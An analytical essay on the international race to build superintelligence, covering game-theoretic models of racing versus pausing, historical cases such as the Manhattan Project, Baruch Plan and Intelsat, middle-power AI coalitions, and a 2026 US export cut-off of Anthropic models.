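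The percentages come from a simplified model and are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same chance of being strong and the same enmity towards every other team. A merger reduces the number of teams without making the merged team stronger, so the table leaves out the benefit of pooling chips and researchers. No team finds less burdensome ways to be safe as the race goes on, and each team chooses its safety level once instead of adjusting it in response to the others.

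In the model, a disaster is also no worse than losing to a hated rival. If the disaster might be human extinction, even a very hostile government could prefer to lose.

### A front-runner that can afford to pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to race or pause, and it allows a disaster to be much worse than defeat. A state that pauses takes maximum precautions, and it can still win if it was far enough ahead. Pausing in this sense resembles what a careful joint project would do.

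Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, and they use the same figure for both states. They base it on surveys, including one of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, but the figure is still a judgement.

The result depends on four variables: the capability gap between the states, the winner's advantage (W), the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence (C), and technological uncertainty (σ). A state that loses to a safe rival gets 1 − W, so at W = 1 it gets nothing. C is measured relative to the value of a safe win, so C = 3 means that a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good. The higher σ is, the more easily chance can overturn a lead.

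Combinations of these variables lead to four outcomes. Roussel and colleagues have two individual states in mind, but it is natural to treat the joint project as the front-runner and the outsider as the laggard.

| Outcome | What the two states do | With a bloc ahead of an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Both work carefully |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other | Diplomacy and inspections could decide the result |
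| Subversion | The front-runner pauses and the laggard races | The bloc stays careful while the outsider tries to overtake it |
| Preemption | Both race | The bloc cuts corners, as a single country would |

With W = 1, σ = 0.1 and a gap of 0.2, the front-runner has an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice. If it pauses while the laggard races, its chance falls to 62%, and the laggard's rises from 12% to 38%.

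The laggard has to decide whether that is worth the danger. If it pauses along with the front-runner, its expected payoff is 0.12. If it races, it has a 38% chance of winning, and winning is worth 0.85 − 0.15C on average. The laggard therefore races if it thinks C, the harm from a catastrophe, is below about 3.6. By a similar calculation, the front-runner pauses if C is above about 1.4, whatever the laggard does.

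Both states therefore race when C is below 1.4, and both pause when it is above 3.6. Between those values, only the front-runner pauses. A bloc in that position could stay careful even if the outsider raced. The outsider would still have a 38% chance of winning, so the overall risk of catastrophe would be 15% of 38%, or a little under 6%, compared with 15% if both raced.

A larger lead greatly improves the bloc's position. With a gap of 0.4, the racing outsider would have about an 8% chance of winning, and the overall risk would be about 1%. But the outsider would be slightly harder to stop from racing. It would now race unless C was above about 4.1, because a state that is far behind has almost no chance of winning if it waits.

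When the gap is zero and C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, both states would like to pause together, but each would race if it expected the other to. A bloc that is only level with the outsider therefore needs the outsider's cooperation to pause, while a bloc with a good lead may not.

In the model, a bloc can also make an outsider more willing to stop by making defeat less bad. With W at 0.7, the loser of a safe race gets 30% of what the winner gets. In the example with a gap of 0.2, the outsider would then pause at a C of about 2.2 instead of 3.6. The equity, access to models and promises about sovereignty in MacAskill's plan could have this effect, but only if the outsider believed the bloc would keep its word after winning.

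More uncertainty also helps. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the outsider's threshold from 3.6 to about 1.6, because a sprint is then less likely to change who wins.

The results are sensitive to these numbers, and the preprint has not been peer-reviewed. Roussel and colleagues expect adding more states to make pausing rational in fewer cases. They also assume that both states have the same C. If the outsider's leaders thought fears of uncontrolled AI were exaggerated, they might race long after the bloc had become too worried to do so. The bloc's members might also disagree with one another about C, a problem that a single front-runner would not have.

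### Why a worse catastrophe might not slow anyone down

Roussel and colleagues find that enough fear of catastrophe stops both sides. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) models two equal players deciding when to deploy AGI and reaches the opposite conclusion.

Let V be the value of AGI, π the chance that it is safe, I the cost of the investment and D the damage a catastrophe would do to each player. The player that deploys second gets a share S of the value. The leader's expected payoff is (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower's is SπV − (1 − π)D. Because (1 − π)D appears in both, it cancels when a player compares leading with following, so a player deploys as soon as V reaches I/((1 − 2S)π), however bad the catastrophe would be.

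Suppose the investment costs 1, AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, each player loses 20 in a catastrophe, and the winner takes everything. Each player would deploy once AGI was worth 1.25, even though deploying has a positive expected value only if AGI is worth more than 6.25. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If each player lost 100 in a catastrophe instead, they would still deploy at 1.25, but the top of the region would rise to 26.25.

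This result depends on the assumption that if one player waits, the other immediately deploys an equally dangerous system, so waiting is pointless because the world faces the same risk either way. In the example from Roussel and colleagues, a front-runner that pauses still has a 62% chance of winning, and if it wins there is no catastrophe. The two models give different results largely because they rest on different assumptions about whether one side's caution makes the world safer. A bloc with a long lead is closer to the Roussel model.

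Tan accepts a version of this point. If reliable monitoring shows that the rival will not be able to deploy AGI for a long time, the leader can ignore the competition and decide whether deployment is worth the risk. But monitoring could be dangerous near the end of the race, because a laggard that sees the leader about to succeed might rush out an unsafe system of its own.

The pressure gets stronger if a player thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's. In the example above, suppose a catastrophe is worth −5, and the player gives its own system an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's 70%. It would then deploy once AGI was worth 0.625, half the previous threshold, to keep the rival from going first. It would deploy even sooner if the catastrophe were worse. This could be a particular problem for a joint project, because its members may have founded it thinking they would be more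 careful than the outsider.

Sharing the prize would reduce this pressure, but the runner-up's share would have to be large. Under Tan's formula, if the loss from a catastrophe is 20, the player that comes second must get about 44% of AGI's value to eliminate the suicide region, and this share approaches half as the loss grows. By comparison, China would get about 0.9% of the equity for good standing under MacAskill's plan.

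Tan expects the harm from a catastrophe to cancel out between every pair of players in a larger race, but he leaves the formal analysis for later and gives no result for a merger that leaves one player outside. If he is right, merging three equal players into two would not make either remaining player wait longer, since two players are enough for the harm to cancel out.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) extends Tan's model to any number of developers. A voluntary matchmaker arranges for pairs of developers to share compute and data, and charges a fee that pays for safety research. The paired developers remain separate, so these deals don't show how a permanent bloc would affect an outsider.

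Pooling can be dangerous because the deal makes both partners' systems more valuable, so both deploy sooner and have less time for safety research. Kapelko finds that expected damage rises unless the fee is large enough to make up for this. Even then, the scheme fails if too much of the research it pays for also makes AI more capable. A joint project that spent all its pooled chips on larger training runs might have the same problem.

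### Whether the outsider would rather stop too

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that states wouldn't want to race if they understood their situation. It assumes, as the case for racing does, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. But if superintelligence is that powerful, a nuclear-armed rival might attack before the project was finished, losing control of the system would be a disaster for the state that built it, and the few people in charge of it could take over their own country. Each state would therefore prefer that nobody built superintelligence, as long as it could trust the others not to.

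Katzke and Futerman call this a "trust dilemma". In a trust dilemma, a player does better by racing only if the other player races, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing no matter what the other does. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

With these payoffs, holding back requires little trust. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, it can expect 10p from holding back and 1 + p from racing. Holding back is better whenever p is above one in nine, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think an agreement could work even if verification were far from perfect.

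However, another of their examples requires much more trust. In it, the United States thinks it would have a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it built one, and that China has a 20% chance of building one if the United States does not. If Chinese superintelligence would be as bad for the United States as losing control, the United States will accept the 10% risk and build, even though it is 80% sure that China would hold back. How much trust states need depends on how much worse they think being dominated would be than risking a catastrophe, which the numbers in the payoff table don't determine.

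Katzke and Futerman reply that an agreement with inspections could lower the 20%. They expect a superintelligence project to need enormous data centres that satellites can see, although they admit that it would be harder to detect if developers could spread training across many sites or use less compute. This is a good reason to seek an agreement with the outsider, but it helps less with a joint project that leaves the outsider out. In that case the outsider has agreed to no inspections, and it sees the bloc as already racing because the bloc is building what both sides should be avoiding.

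Katzke and Futerman also describe a dilemma that would apply to the bloc's security. If the outsider can steal the bloc's research, it can keep up, which leaves the bloc little time for safety. If it can't, it has more reason to use force. Katzke and Futerman think a project could avoid a serious risk of war only if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, did not know how far the project had got, or thought they could win the race themselves. A bloc founded by public treaty would struggle to hide its purpose, and a rival that expects to win is probably too close for the bloc to slow down.

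### Whether winning would decide everything

The case for racing is weaker if the first state to build AGI would not dominate the rest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to doubt that it would. AI may improve gradually, so a state one step behind the leader could still defend itself and only a state many steps behind would be helpless. It may also be hard to get that far ahead, because catching up is often easier than advancing the frontier. Rivals could also steal the model weights. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, and only level five would stop the best-resourced states.

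They show how much this matters by adjusting the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma. At first, a state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both states hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it alone holds back. They lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1 because a race is dangerous. They also doubt that racing alone would bring a decisive advantage, so they lower that payoff from 4 to 3. A state that is certain its rival will hold back then has nothing to gain by racing.

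But a state still does better by racing if its rival races, so even a small doubt about the rival is enough to make racing the better choice. If there is a 5% chance that the rival will race, holding back is worth 2.85 on average and racing is worth 2.90. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum caution that only the order of the payoffs matters, not the exact numbers, and that extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, but they think that no rival is certain to race and that a state that holds back makes others less likely to race.

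These doubts about winning make defeat less frightening, which corresponds to lower enmity in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. But if the outsider can catch up by copying or stealing, the bloc's lead is also shorter. When everyone's capability is known, the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity, so if both halved, the bloc would be no more careful than before.

Fear that the joint project will gain a decisive advantage could make an outsider hurry, even if that fear is groundless. The US government's 2025 AI plan has "Winning the Race" in its title, which suggests that the government may consider second place unsafe.

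## Past joint projects that left a major power out

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the nearest historical parallel to a joint superintelligence project with major powers outside it. The United States ran it during the Second World War with help from Britain and Canada. They hoped to beat Germany to the bomb and kept the work secret from the Soviet Union, although it was an ally. Later satellite and physics projects also left major powers out but did not start an arms race.

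### The race against Germany

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and in 1939 Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) finds that the German programme did not get far. Germany surrendered in May 1945, but the Manhattan Project carried on and tested its first bomb in July. The United States dropped two on Japan in August. A superintelligence project founded to beat China might also continue even if China turned out to be far behind, because by then its members would have spent the money and found other uses for the result.

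The partnership with Britain began badly. Britain was ahead in 1941, when Roosevelt suggested coordinating or even merging the two countries' work, but Churchill took two months to reply and the programmes stayed separate. By the summer of 1942 the Americans had overtaken the British. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British work, warned Churchill that it was a "dwindling asset" and that Britain would soon have nothing to bring to a merger. American officials had come to the same conclusion and stopped sharing most of what they knew.

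Britain rejoined the atomic bomb project through the Quebec Agreement, which Roosevelt and Churchill signed on 19 August 1943. According to the text in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), the two countries agreed never to use the bomb against each other, or against anyone else without each other's consent. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would agree the programme of work and allocate scarce materials. Scientists working on the same problems would exchange their research freely, but the committee would decide case by case how much to share about building large plants.

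Neither the United States nor Britain could tell a third party about the atomic bomb project unless the other agreed, so each could veto letting anyone else in. The United States used its veto in 1944, when it learned that Britain had promised to share nuclear information with France after the war, and Britain then broke the promise.

Roosevelt and Churchill also considered telling the Soviet Union about the bomb project. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged them in 1944 to do so and to start negotiating over international control, because he expected an arms race otherwise. That September, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of Roosevelt's senior science officials, advised that other countries could catch up within four years and that too much secrecy might lead to a race with the Soviet Union. That month Roosevelt and Churchill decided to keep the project secret and to make enquiries about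 Bohr, according to Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill “Tube Alloys” Deal* (1944). ("Tube Alloys" was the British code name for the project.) The committee set up at Quebec later discussed what the President should do if Stalin pressed for details. According to the minutes by Bundy and Makins, the President might say he was not prepared to take the matter further for now.

Stalin's government already knew a good deal about the British and American atomic bomb project. A Soviet agent had passed on the main British report of 1941, and another sent Moscow details of the Quebec Agreement sixteen days after Roosevelt and Churchill signed it. The US Congress did not hear of the agreement until 1947. Because Britain and the US pooled their scientists, Klaus Fuchs, the most important of the spies, came to the Los Alamos laboratory as part of the British team. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific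 head of the Soviet programme, wrote requests for the technical information he wanted, according to a Wilson Center article on Soviet espionage.

The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, four years and a month after the first American test. Bush and Conant had expected a gap of about that length, but Zaidi and Dafoe report that the test surprised most American intelligence and military planners. The United States responded by developing the hydrogen bomb. The number of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

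### How much the exclusion mattered

Nobody offered the Soviet Union a place in the Manhattan Project, so it is hard to say how much of the nuclear arms race came from leaving it out. The warnings from Bohr, Bush and Conant suggest that exclusion mattered, as does the fact that the Soviet Union sped up its programme after the United States used the bomb on Japan.

By August 1945, when Soviet leaders learned that the atomic bomb worked, they had known for almost two years that their allies were hiding the Manhattan Project from them. They had started their own programme during the war, before the United States had a bomb.

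Britain was a member of the wartime bomb project, but even before the Quebec Agreement its ministers had told American officials that they wanted cooperation to continue after the war so that Britain would have nuclear weapons of its own. If an ally with a veto over the bomb's use still wanted its own bomb, the Soviet Union would probably have wanted one too, even as a member. Exclusion may have made the Soviet programme more urgent and the later talks on control more hostile, but Soviet ambition seems enough to explain the race itself. A superintelligence project that admitted China could have the same problem if China wanted a system that no other government could switch off.

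The American monopoly also suggests that being the only country with a powerful weapon does not guarantee a decisive advantage. For four years only the United States had atomic bombs, yet it neither disarmed the Soviet Union nor stopped the Soviet bomb programme. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, began to support international control after he realised that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations with the Soviets.

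A superintelligence might be more useful to its owners than the bomb was. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that more nuclear weapons add little once a country can reliably strike back after an attack, whereas they see no obvious point at which better AI stops being worth having. A four-year lead, like the one the United States had with the bomb, might then be long enough for the leader to make its position permanent. Zaidi and Dafoe also think accidents are easier to prevent with nuclear weapons than with AI, because a bomb is not a complex system that adapts to its surroundings. The worst dangers from the Manhattan Project came from people using the bomb on purpose, so the project is weak evidence on whether a rival would push a joint AI project to skimp on safety.

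### How the United States cut off Britain

The partners fell out within a year of the war's end. In the State Department memorandum *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, Arneson traces the dispute to a promise of "full and effective cooperation" that President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada signed in November 1945. Britain was starting its own programme and wanted American help with plutonium reactors. Clement Attlee, the British Prime Minister, argued that Britain was entitled to that help because it had given up its own work during the war. Truman answered that the promise covered only basic science and that nobody had told him otherwise when he signed it.

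American officials were also uneasy about building plutonium reactors in a country as exposed to attack as Britain. They also worried that a new agreement would have to be registered with the United Nations, which could disrupt the upcoming talks on international control. The effort to include the Soviet Union therefore gave the United States a reason to limit cooperation with Britain, its existing partner.

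In August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which stopped the government from sharing nuclear secrets with any other country. Congress had passed it without knowing about the Quebec Agreement, or about Roosevelt's 1944 promise to Churchill that full collaboration would continue after the war. According to a note in the State Department's edition of the 1944 text, American officials had no authenticated copy after Roosevelt died. It turned up many years later among the papers of his naval aide, apparently because someone had thought "Tube Alloys", the code name for the atomic project, referred to guns or boilers.

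Britain's best bargaining chip was uranium. From July 1946 Britain and the United States split new ore equally, and Britain piled up more than it could use while the United States ran short. In January 1948 they replaced the Quebec Agreement with a looser arrangement that gave the United States most of the ore. Britain got an exchange of information in nine agreed areas, which Arneson admits was more restricted in practice than the British would have liked. Britain also lost its veto over the use of the bomb.

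By then a British cabinet committee had already decided to build a bomb. Ministers feared that the United States might withdraw from Europe and that Britain might stop being a great power, and the American cut-off added to both fears. Britain tested its bomb in October 1952. In 1958, after Britain had shown that it could build nuclear weapons alone, the United States changed the law and resumed cooperation.

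A government invited into an American-led superintelligence project could reasonably decide to keep its own programme. If several members did so, the project would have rivals among its members as well as outside. MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI proposes kill switches and a divided key, which are meant to give members a safeguard that a new president or law could not take away.

Forethought argues that the United States depends on its allies more for AGI than it did for satellites, because the Netherlands and Taiwan have roles in the chip industry that nobody else can currently fill. Those roles can be used in bargaining, much as uranium was. The parallel with Britain is not exact, however, because Britain could build its own bomb, while most of these allies could not build a frontier AI programme of their own.

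### The attempt to include everyone

In 1946 the United States proposed a scheme that would have included the Soviet Union. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, and four other consultants drafted it for a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. They assumed that inspections alone would not work, because a country could run a secret weapons programme behind a civilian one.

The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could be used for weapons. Anyone else found mining uranium or running such a plant would obviously be breaking the rules. The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that if the scheme collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil, no country would be far ahead. Countries could still run power stations on uranium that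 the authority had "denatured" to make it useless for bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe note that denaturing uranium in this way is not technically possible, although people believed it was at the time.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had chosen to present the plan to the United Nations, made it much tougher. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that the report deliberately omitted any mention of enforcement or of the veto held by the Security Council's five permanent members. Baruch wanted set penalties that no country could veto. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded with his own plan five days later.

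| | Acheson-Lilienthal report (March 1946) | Baruch Plan (June 1946) | Gromyko Plan (June 1946) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | An international authority owns all mines and all dangerous plants | The authority owns or manages dangerous plants and inspects or licenses the rest | Countries ban the bomb and two UN committees oversee the ban |
| Veto | Not mentioned | None on atomic matters | Kept |
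| Punishment | Not mentioned | Swift and certain, possibly by atomic attack | Under each country's own laws |
| American bombs | Handed over in phases after the authority starts work | Given up once no other country can build one | Destroyed within three months |

The order of steps in Baruch's plan was a serious problem for Moscow. The Soviet Union would have had to let the authority survey its resources at the start, while the United States would have given up its bombs only at the end. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have withdrawn halfway through and lost very little. By then, the Soviet Union would already have told the only country with atomic bombs where its mines and plants were.

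Giving up the veto would also have let a majority that usually sided with the United States overrule the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto was probably worthless to both sides, because the only real punishment for a great power was the threat of war, which no voting rule could prevent.

The Americans refused to disarm first because they were sending their soldiers home while a large Soviet army remained in Europe, and they saw the bomb as their protection until controls were working, according to OSTI's *international control*, a US Energy Department history. On 31 December 1946 ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and their abstentions were understood as a veto. The Commission kept discussing the plan into 1948, although by early 1947 it had no chance of being adopted.

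The United States and the Soviet Union kept working on nuclear weapons throughout the Baruch Plan talks, so the failure of the talks removed a possible way out of an arms race that had already started. A preface to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's later study, *The Baruch Plan*, instead describes the arms race as following the failure.

Historians disagree about whether either government wanted the talks to succeed. Zaidi and Dafoe, who draw heavily on the historian Gregg Herken, think Oppenheimer and his colleagues sincerely believed in their plan. They suggest that Baruch changed it partly to limit the American risk if Moscow cheated and partly because he didn't want to deliver someone else's proposal. The historian Shane Maddock, whom they also cite, describes another reading, that Baruch meant his plan as propaganda from the start.

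The Soviet position is harder to interpret because historians have had less evidence. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, an essay by David Holloway, uses papers from Stalin's archive, most of them from the last three months of 1946. The introduction to the same papers in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* concludes that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

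Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the Baruch Plan would probably have failed even with gentler terms, because the two governments had conflicting interests around the world and had distrusted each other since early 1945. If they are right, we can learn little from it about which terms might work between governments that do want a deal. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) draws the broader lesson that, for superintelligence, a single powerful monopoly may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. One failure at the start of the Cold War is weak evidence for this, but it should worry supporters of MAGIC, because MAGIC's monopoly on advanced AI would closely resemble the one Oppenheimer wanted for uranium.

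Conditions today are better in some ways. Zaidi and Dafoe think today's great powers know more about each other than those of the 1940s did, and have less directly opposed interests. But after Hiroshima, everyone knew what a bomb could do, whereas many governments may not believe in the worst dangers of AI until it is too late. It would also be harder to verify that the last country to disarm had done so, because inspectors can watch a country dismantle its bombs but cannot easily be sure that it has deleted every copy of a model's weights.

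### Intelsat and the rival that nobody feared

Intelsat also began with a race. In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first man in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. One of their answers was a worldwide network of communications satellites, a technology in which the Americans were ahead. Kennedy wanted a quick victory, and he wanted developing countries to get broadcasts and telephone links from the United States before the Soviet Union could provide them.

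The United States negotiated with Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia outside the United Nations, partly because it feared that the Soviet Union would deliberately slow the talks. The countries signed interim agreements in 1964, after only two years. Each country's share of the votes depended on its use of international telephones, and the rules guaranteed that the American share could never fall below 50.5%. In practice, though, members took most decisions unanimously, according to Forethought. European governments had considered threatening to build a rival network but gave up the idea because they lacked the technology.

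American control of Intelsat did not last. Permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40% and made it easier for members to set up regional systems. The American company that managed Intelsat had to hand over the job by 1979. The Americans had expected to lose influence and thought this a fair exchange for making the early decisions, such as which kind of satellite to use.

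The Soviet Union launched its own network, Intersputnik, in 1971, two years after Intelsat achieved global coverage. The Soviets were in no hurry because they were behind in the technology and most of their long-distance calls were within their own borders. Intersputnik stayed small, and Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade without having to forbid outsiders from competing.

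Neither Intelsat nor Intersputnik put the other's users in danger. A telephone company that sent calls through Intelsat was no worse off if another country's calls went through Intersputnik, and a government that started late could still buy a share in a network or build its own. The armed forces kept their most secret communications on their own satellites. The superpowers kept racing to build missiles, which used the same rockets that launched satellites, but Intelsat had no part in that race.

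AGI would be harder to divide this way. Forethought concedes that AGI's military uses would matter more than those of communications satellites, and suggests that AI might one day help check that nobody uses a shared model for military work. Even then, a member could learn from the civilian model how to train a military one. A country outside the project would have to worry about both models, whereas the Soviet Union could safely ignore most of what Intelsat did.

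### CERN and ITER

Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union joined CERN, and in 1956 the Soviet Union and its allies founded a rival physics laboratory at Dubna, near Moscow. But CERN's founding treaty rules out military work and requires CERN to publish its results, so outsiders could read what its members had learned.

Almost every major power is a partner in ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Its members are the United States, China, Russia, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and India, and Russia remained a member after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Rivals can evidently keep a joint project going through a severe conflict, at least when the goal is a source of electricity that is decades away and gives nobody power over anyone else.

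### What separates the cases

| Project and outsider | Military value of coming first | What the members knew of the outsider's progress | Outsider's ability to build its own | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project and Germany | Very high | Little for most of the war | Weak | The Allies raced a country that was far behind |
| Manhattan Project and the Soviet Union | Very high | Little until the test of 1949 | Strong, with help from spies | Arms race |
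| Intelsat and the Soviet Union | Low for the shared network | They knew it was behind | Adequate but slow | A small rival network |
| CERN and the superpowers | Almost none | A lot, because physicists publish | Strong | Separate laboratories |

An arms race began when an outsider could build its own version and had reason to think that second place would leave it at another country's mercy. The ability alone was not enough to cause a race. Both superpowers could build particle accelerators as good as CERN's, and nobody minded.

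Because they had poor information, the Americans overestimated Germany, and most of their experts underestimated the Soviet Union. A joint superintelligence project that underestimated China in the same way might plan a long pause that it didn't have time for.

Zaidi and Dafoe think a government can detect nuclear tests and missile deployments on its own more easily than it can check on AI. AI companies do sell models to the public, and a rival can measure how good those models are. But it cannot measure the models that companies or governments keep private, and these would matter most near the end of a race.

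Zaidi and Dafoe also warn against relying too much on the outcome of the nuclear case, since a single large shock could have changed it. How governments behaved along the way is better evidence. Britain, for example, wanted its own bomb even while it was a partner in the American project, and it had far less to fear from the United States than China would from an American-led superintelligence project.

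## Coalitions without the United States and China

Few American allies could build frontier AI alone, as Britain did with the atomic bomb, but several might manage it together. A coalition of middle powers would not include the United States or China, so it could not end the race by bringing them into one project. It could still affect the race, either by adding a third competitor or by giving its members enough influence to restrain both countries.

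### The Oxford blueprint

Abecassis and colleagues, who include the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, compare a partnership with three alternatives and argue that only the partnership would let middle powers avoid choosing between dependency and weakness.

A country could buy access to closed models such as GPT or Claude, but this creates the dependency that Abecassis and colleagues warn about. It could download open models, whose developers publish the weights, but these are behind the frontier. Abecassis and colleagues put the lag at more than six months in one place and at about three months, for some capabilities, in another. They expect security agencies in the leading countries to press developers to stop publishing weights once open models become dangerous enough. A country could also back a national champion, but this would be expensive and would probably still fall short.

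The partnership would have a few core research centres, fewer than one per member, so that each had a critical mass of good researchers. It could link national data centres to train a model together. Members could contribute money, chips, data or people, and their rights to use the models could depend on how much they put in. They would also share the cost of expert-labelled training data, which each American company now pays for separately.

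Abecassis and colleagues think the partnership doesn't have to match American spending. They propose that it run many small experiments and only a few large training runs, and look for better methods instead of relying on scale. They also think it could specialise in reliable models, because firms in high-value industries won't deploy AI widely until they trust it.

The plan looks weakest on cost. A group of rich countries could afford the $6.6 billion training run and the $20.6 billion cluster that Abecassis and colleagues project for 2028. But the notes to their memo list much higher forecasts, including one by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that clusters will cost hundreds of billions of dollars by then. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* puts expected capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at over $700 billion in 2026 alone, or about $20.6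 billion every eleven days.

The comparison is a little unfair, since much of that money pays for serving customers, which a research project wouldn't have to do at first. But if the partnership budgeted $20 billion for a cluster and a frontier cluster turned out to cost $200 billion, it would have to raise ten times as much or fall behind.

Abecassis and colleagues reply that the partnership "need not dominate the frontier to exert meaningful influence". They argue that even in second or third place, it would make its members more productive, strengthen their armed forces and give them more say in international negotiations. If it never got close to the frontier, its members would still have brought researchers home and built data centres they could use for other things. But Abecassis and colleagues concede that only models able to compete with the best would free the members from dependency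 and weakness, which was the partnership's main purpose.

### The Fable 5 cut-off

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for everyone. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

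Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards that might let people use the model to find software flaws. It replied that the flaws found this way were minor and that other public models could find them too. The dispute was between the US government and an American company, and Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, thinks officials did not seriously consider the effect on allies.

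About 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries had been using Mythos 5 to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure such as power, water and health systems, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*.

G7 leaders met in France a few days later. The European Union said the decision showed that the EU needed "technological sovereignty", and Canada's leader warned against relying on a few American companies, according to Semafor's *White House’s Anthropic block set to dominate G7*. President Macron urged the United States to share its best models and promised more money for French AI in case it didn't, according to Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026).

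Several governments wanted the United States to recognise them as "trusted partners". According to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026), this status would let countries or companies use advanced models to improve their cyber-defences. Clubic reports that the summit ended without an agreement on it. According to Constantin's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026), the heads of the two companies proposed an American-led coalition to set rules for AI, but this also produced no commitments.

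The United States lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited two weeks of work with Anthropic (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). There is little sign that the allies' appeals were decisive. Even successful appeals would not have made the allies much more independent, because they mostly asked for access to American models.

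Critics quoted in NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) argued that the cut-off also gave Chinese developers time to catch up with American ones.

### What a serious attempt would cost

Leicht, who works at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, wrote *The Moonshot* during the cut-off. He estimates that a coalition of middle powers would need about $500 billion over four years to reach the frontier.

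| What the money would buy | Leicht's estimate |
|---|---|
| About 3 million Nvidia chips of the Blackwell generation, which followed the H100, in fairly secure data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Help with energy bills, payments to host regions and other compensation to keep voters on side | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Existing AI companies, such as Mistral and Cohere | $25 billion |
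| Rented chips and existing supercomputers, to use until the new data centres are ready | $25 billion |
| Electricity and improvements to the grid | $13 billion |
| Access to foreign AI coding agents | $3 billion |

Leicht warns that his chip figures might be off by a lot. One of his staffing figures also looks too high. He budgets about $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, but paying them the $5–8 million a year he proposes would cost at most $4.8 billion over four years. The difference is only 1% of the total.

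Three million chips would be about six times as many as the European Union plans for its five gigafactories. But $500 billion over four years is $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of what the five American companies expect to spend in 2026. Leicht based his estimate on the computing power that a single American AI developer has on order.

The price will probably rise if governments wait. Leicht expects every six months of delay to add about $100 billion, according to Tom Reed's summary of an interview with him. Carnegie Endowment (2026) calculates that a one-year delay would cost an American data centre more than a doubling of electricity prices would, so a coalition might do better to build where it can get permits and power quickly than where electricity is cheapest.

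Getting enough countries to join and stay could be harder than raising the money. Leicht thinks the likely core is the European Union, Canada and Australia. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, partly because they need American security guarantees. The United States could also break up the coalition by offering one member large data centres and an exemption from export controls. Leicht proposes that members irreversibly commit most of their money and infrastructure, so that a country that left early would lose its contribution.

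The coalition would also need American chips to build a rival to American AI. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield". If the United States stopped chip sales, the coalition would stop supplying what American chip companies need, such as the Dutch company ASML's machines for making advanced chips, which no other company produces. Nvidia would then have a strong reason to lobby the US government to back down.

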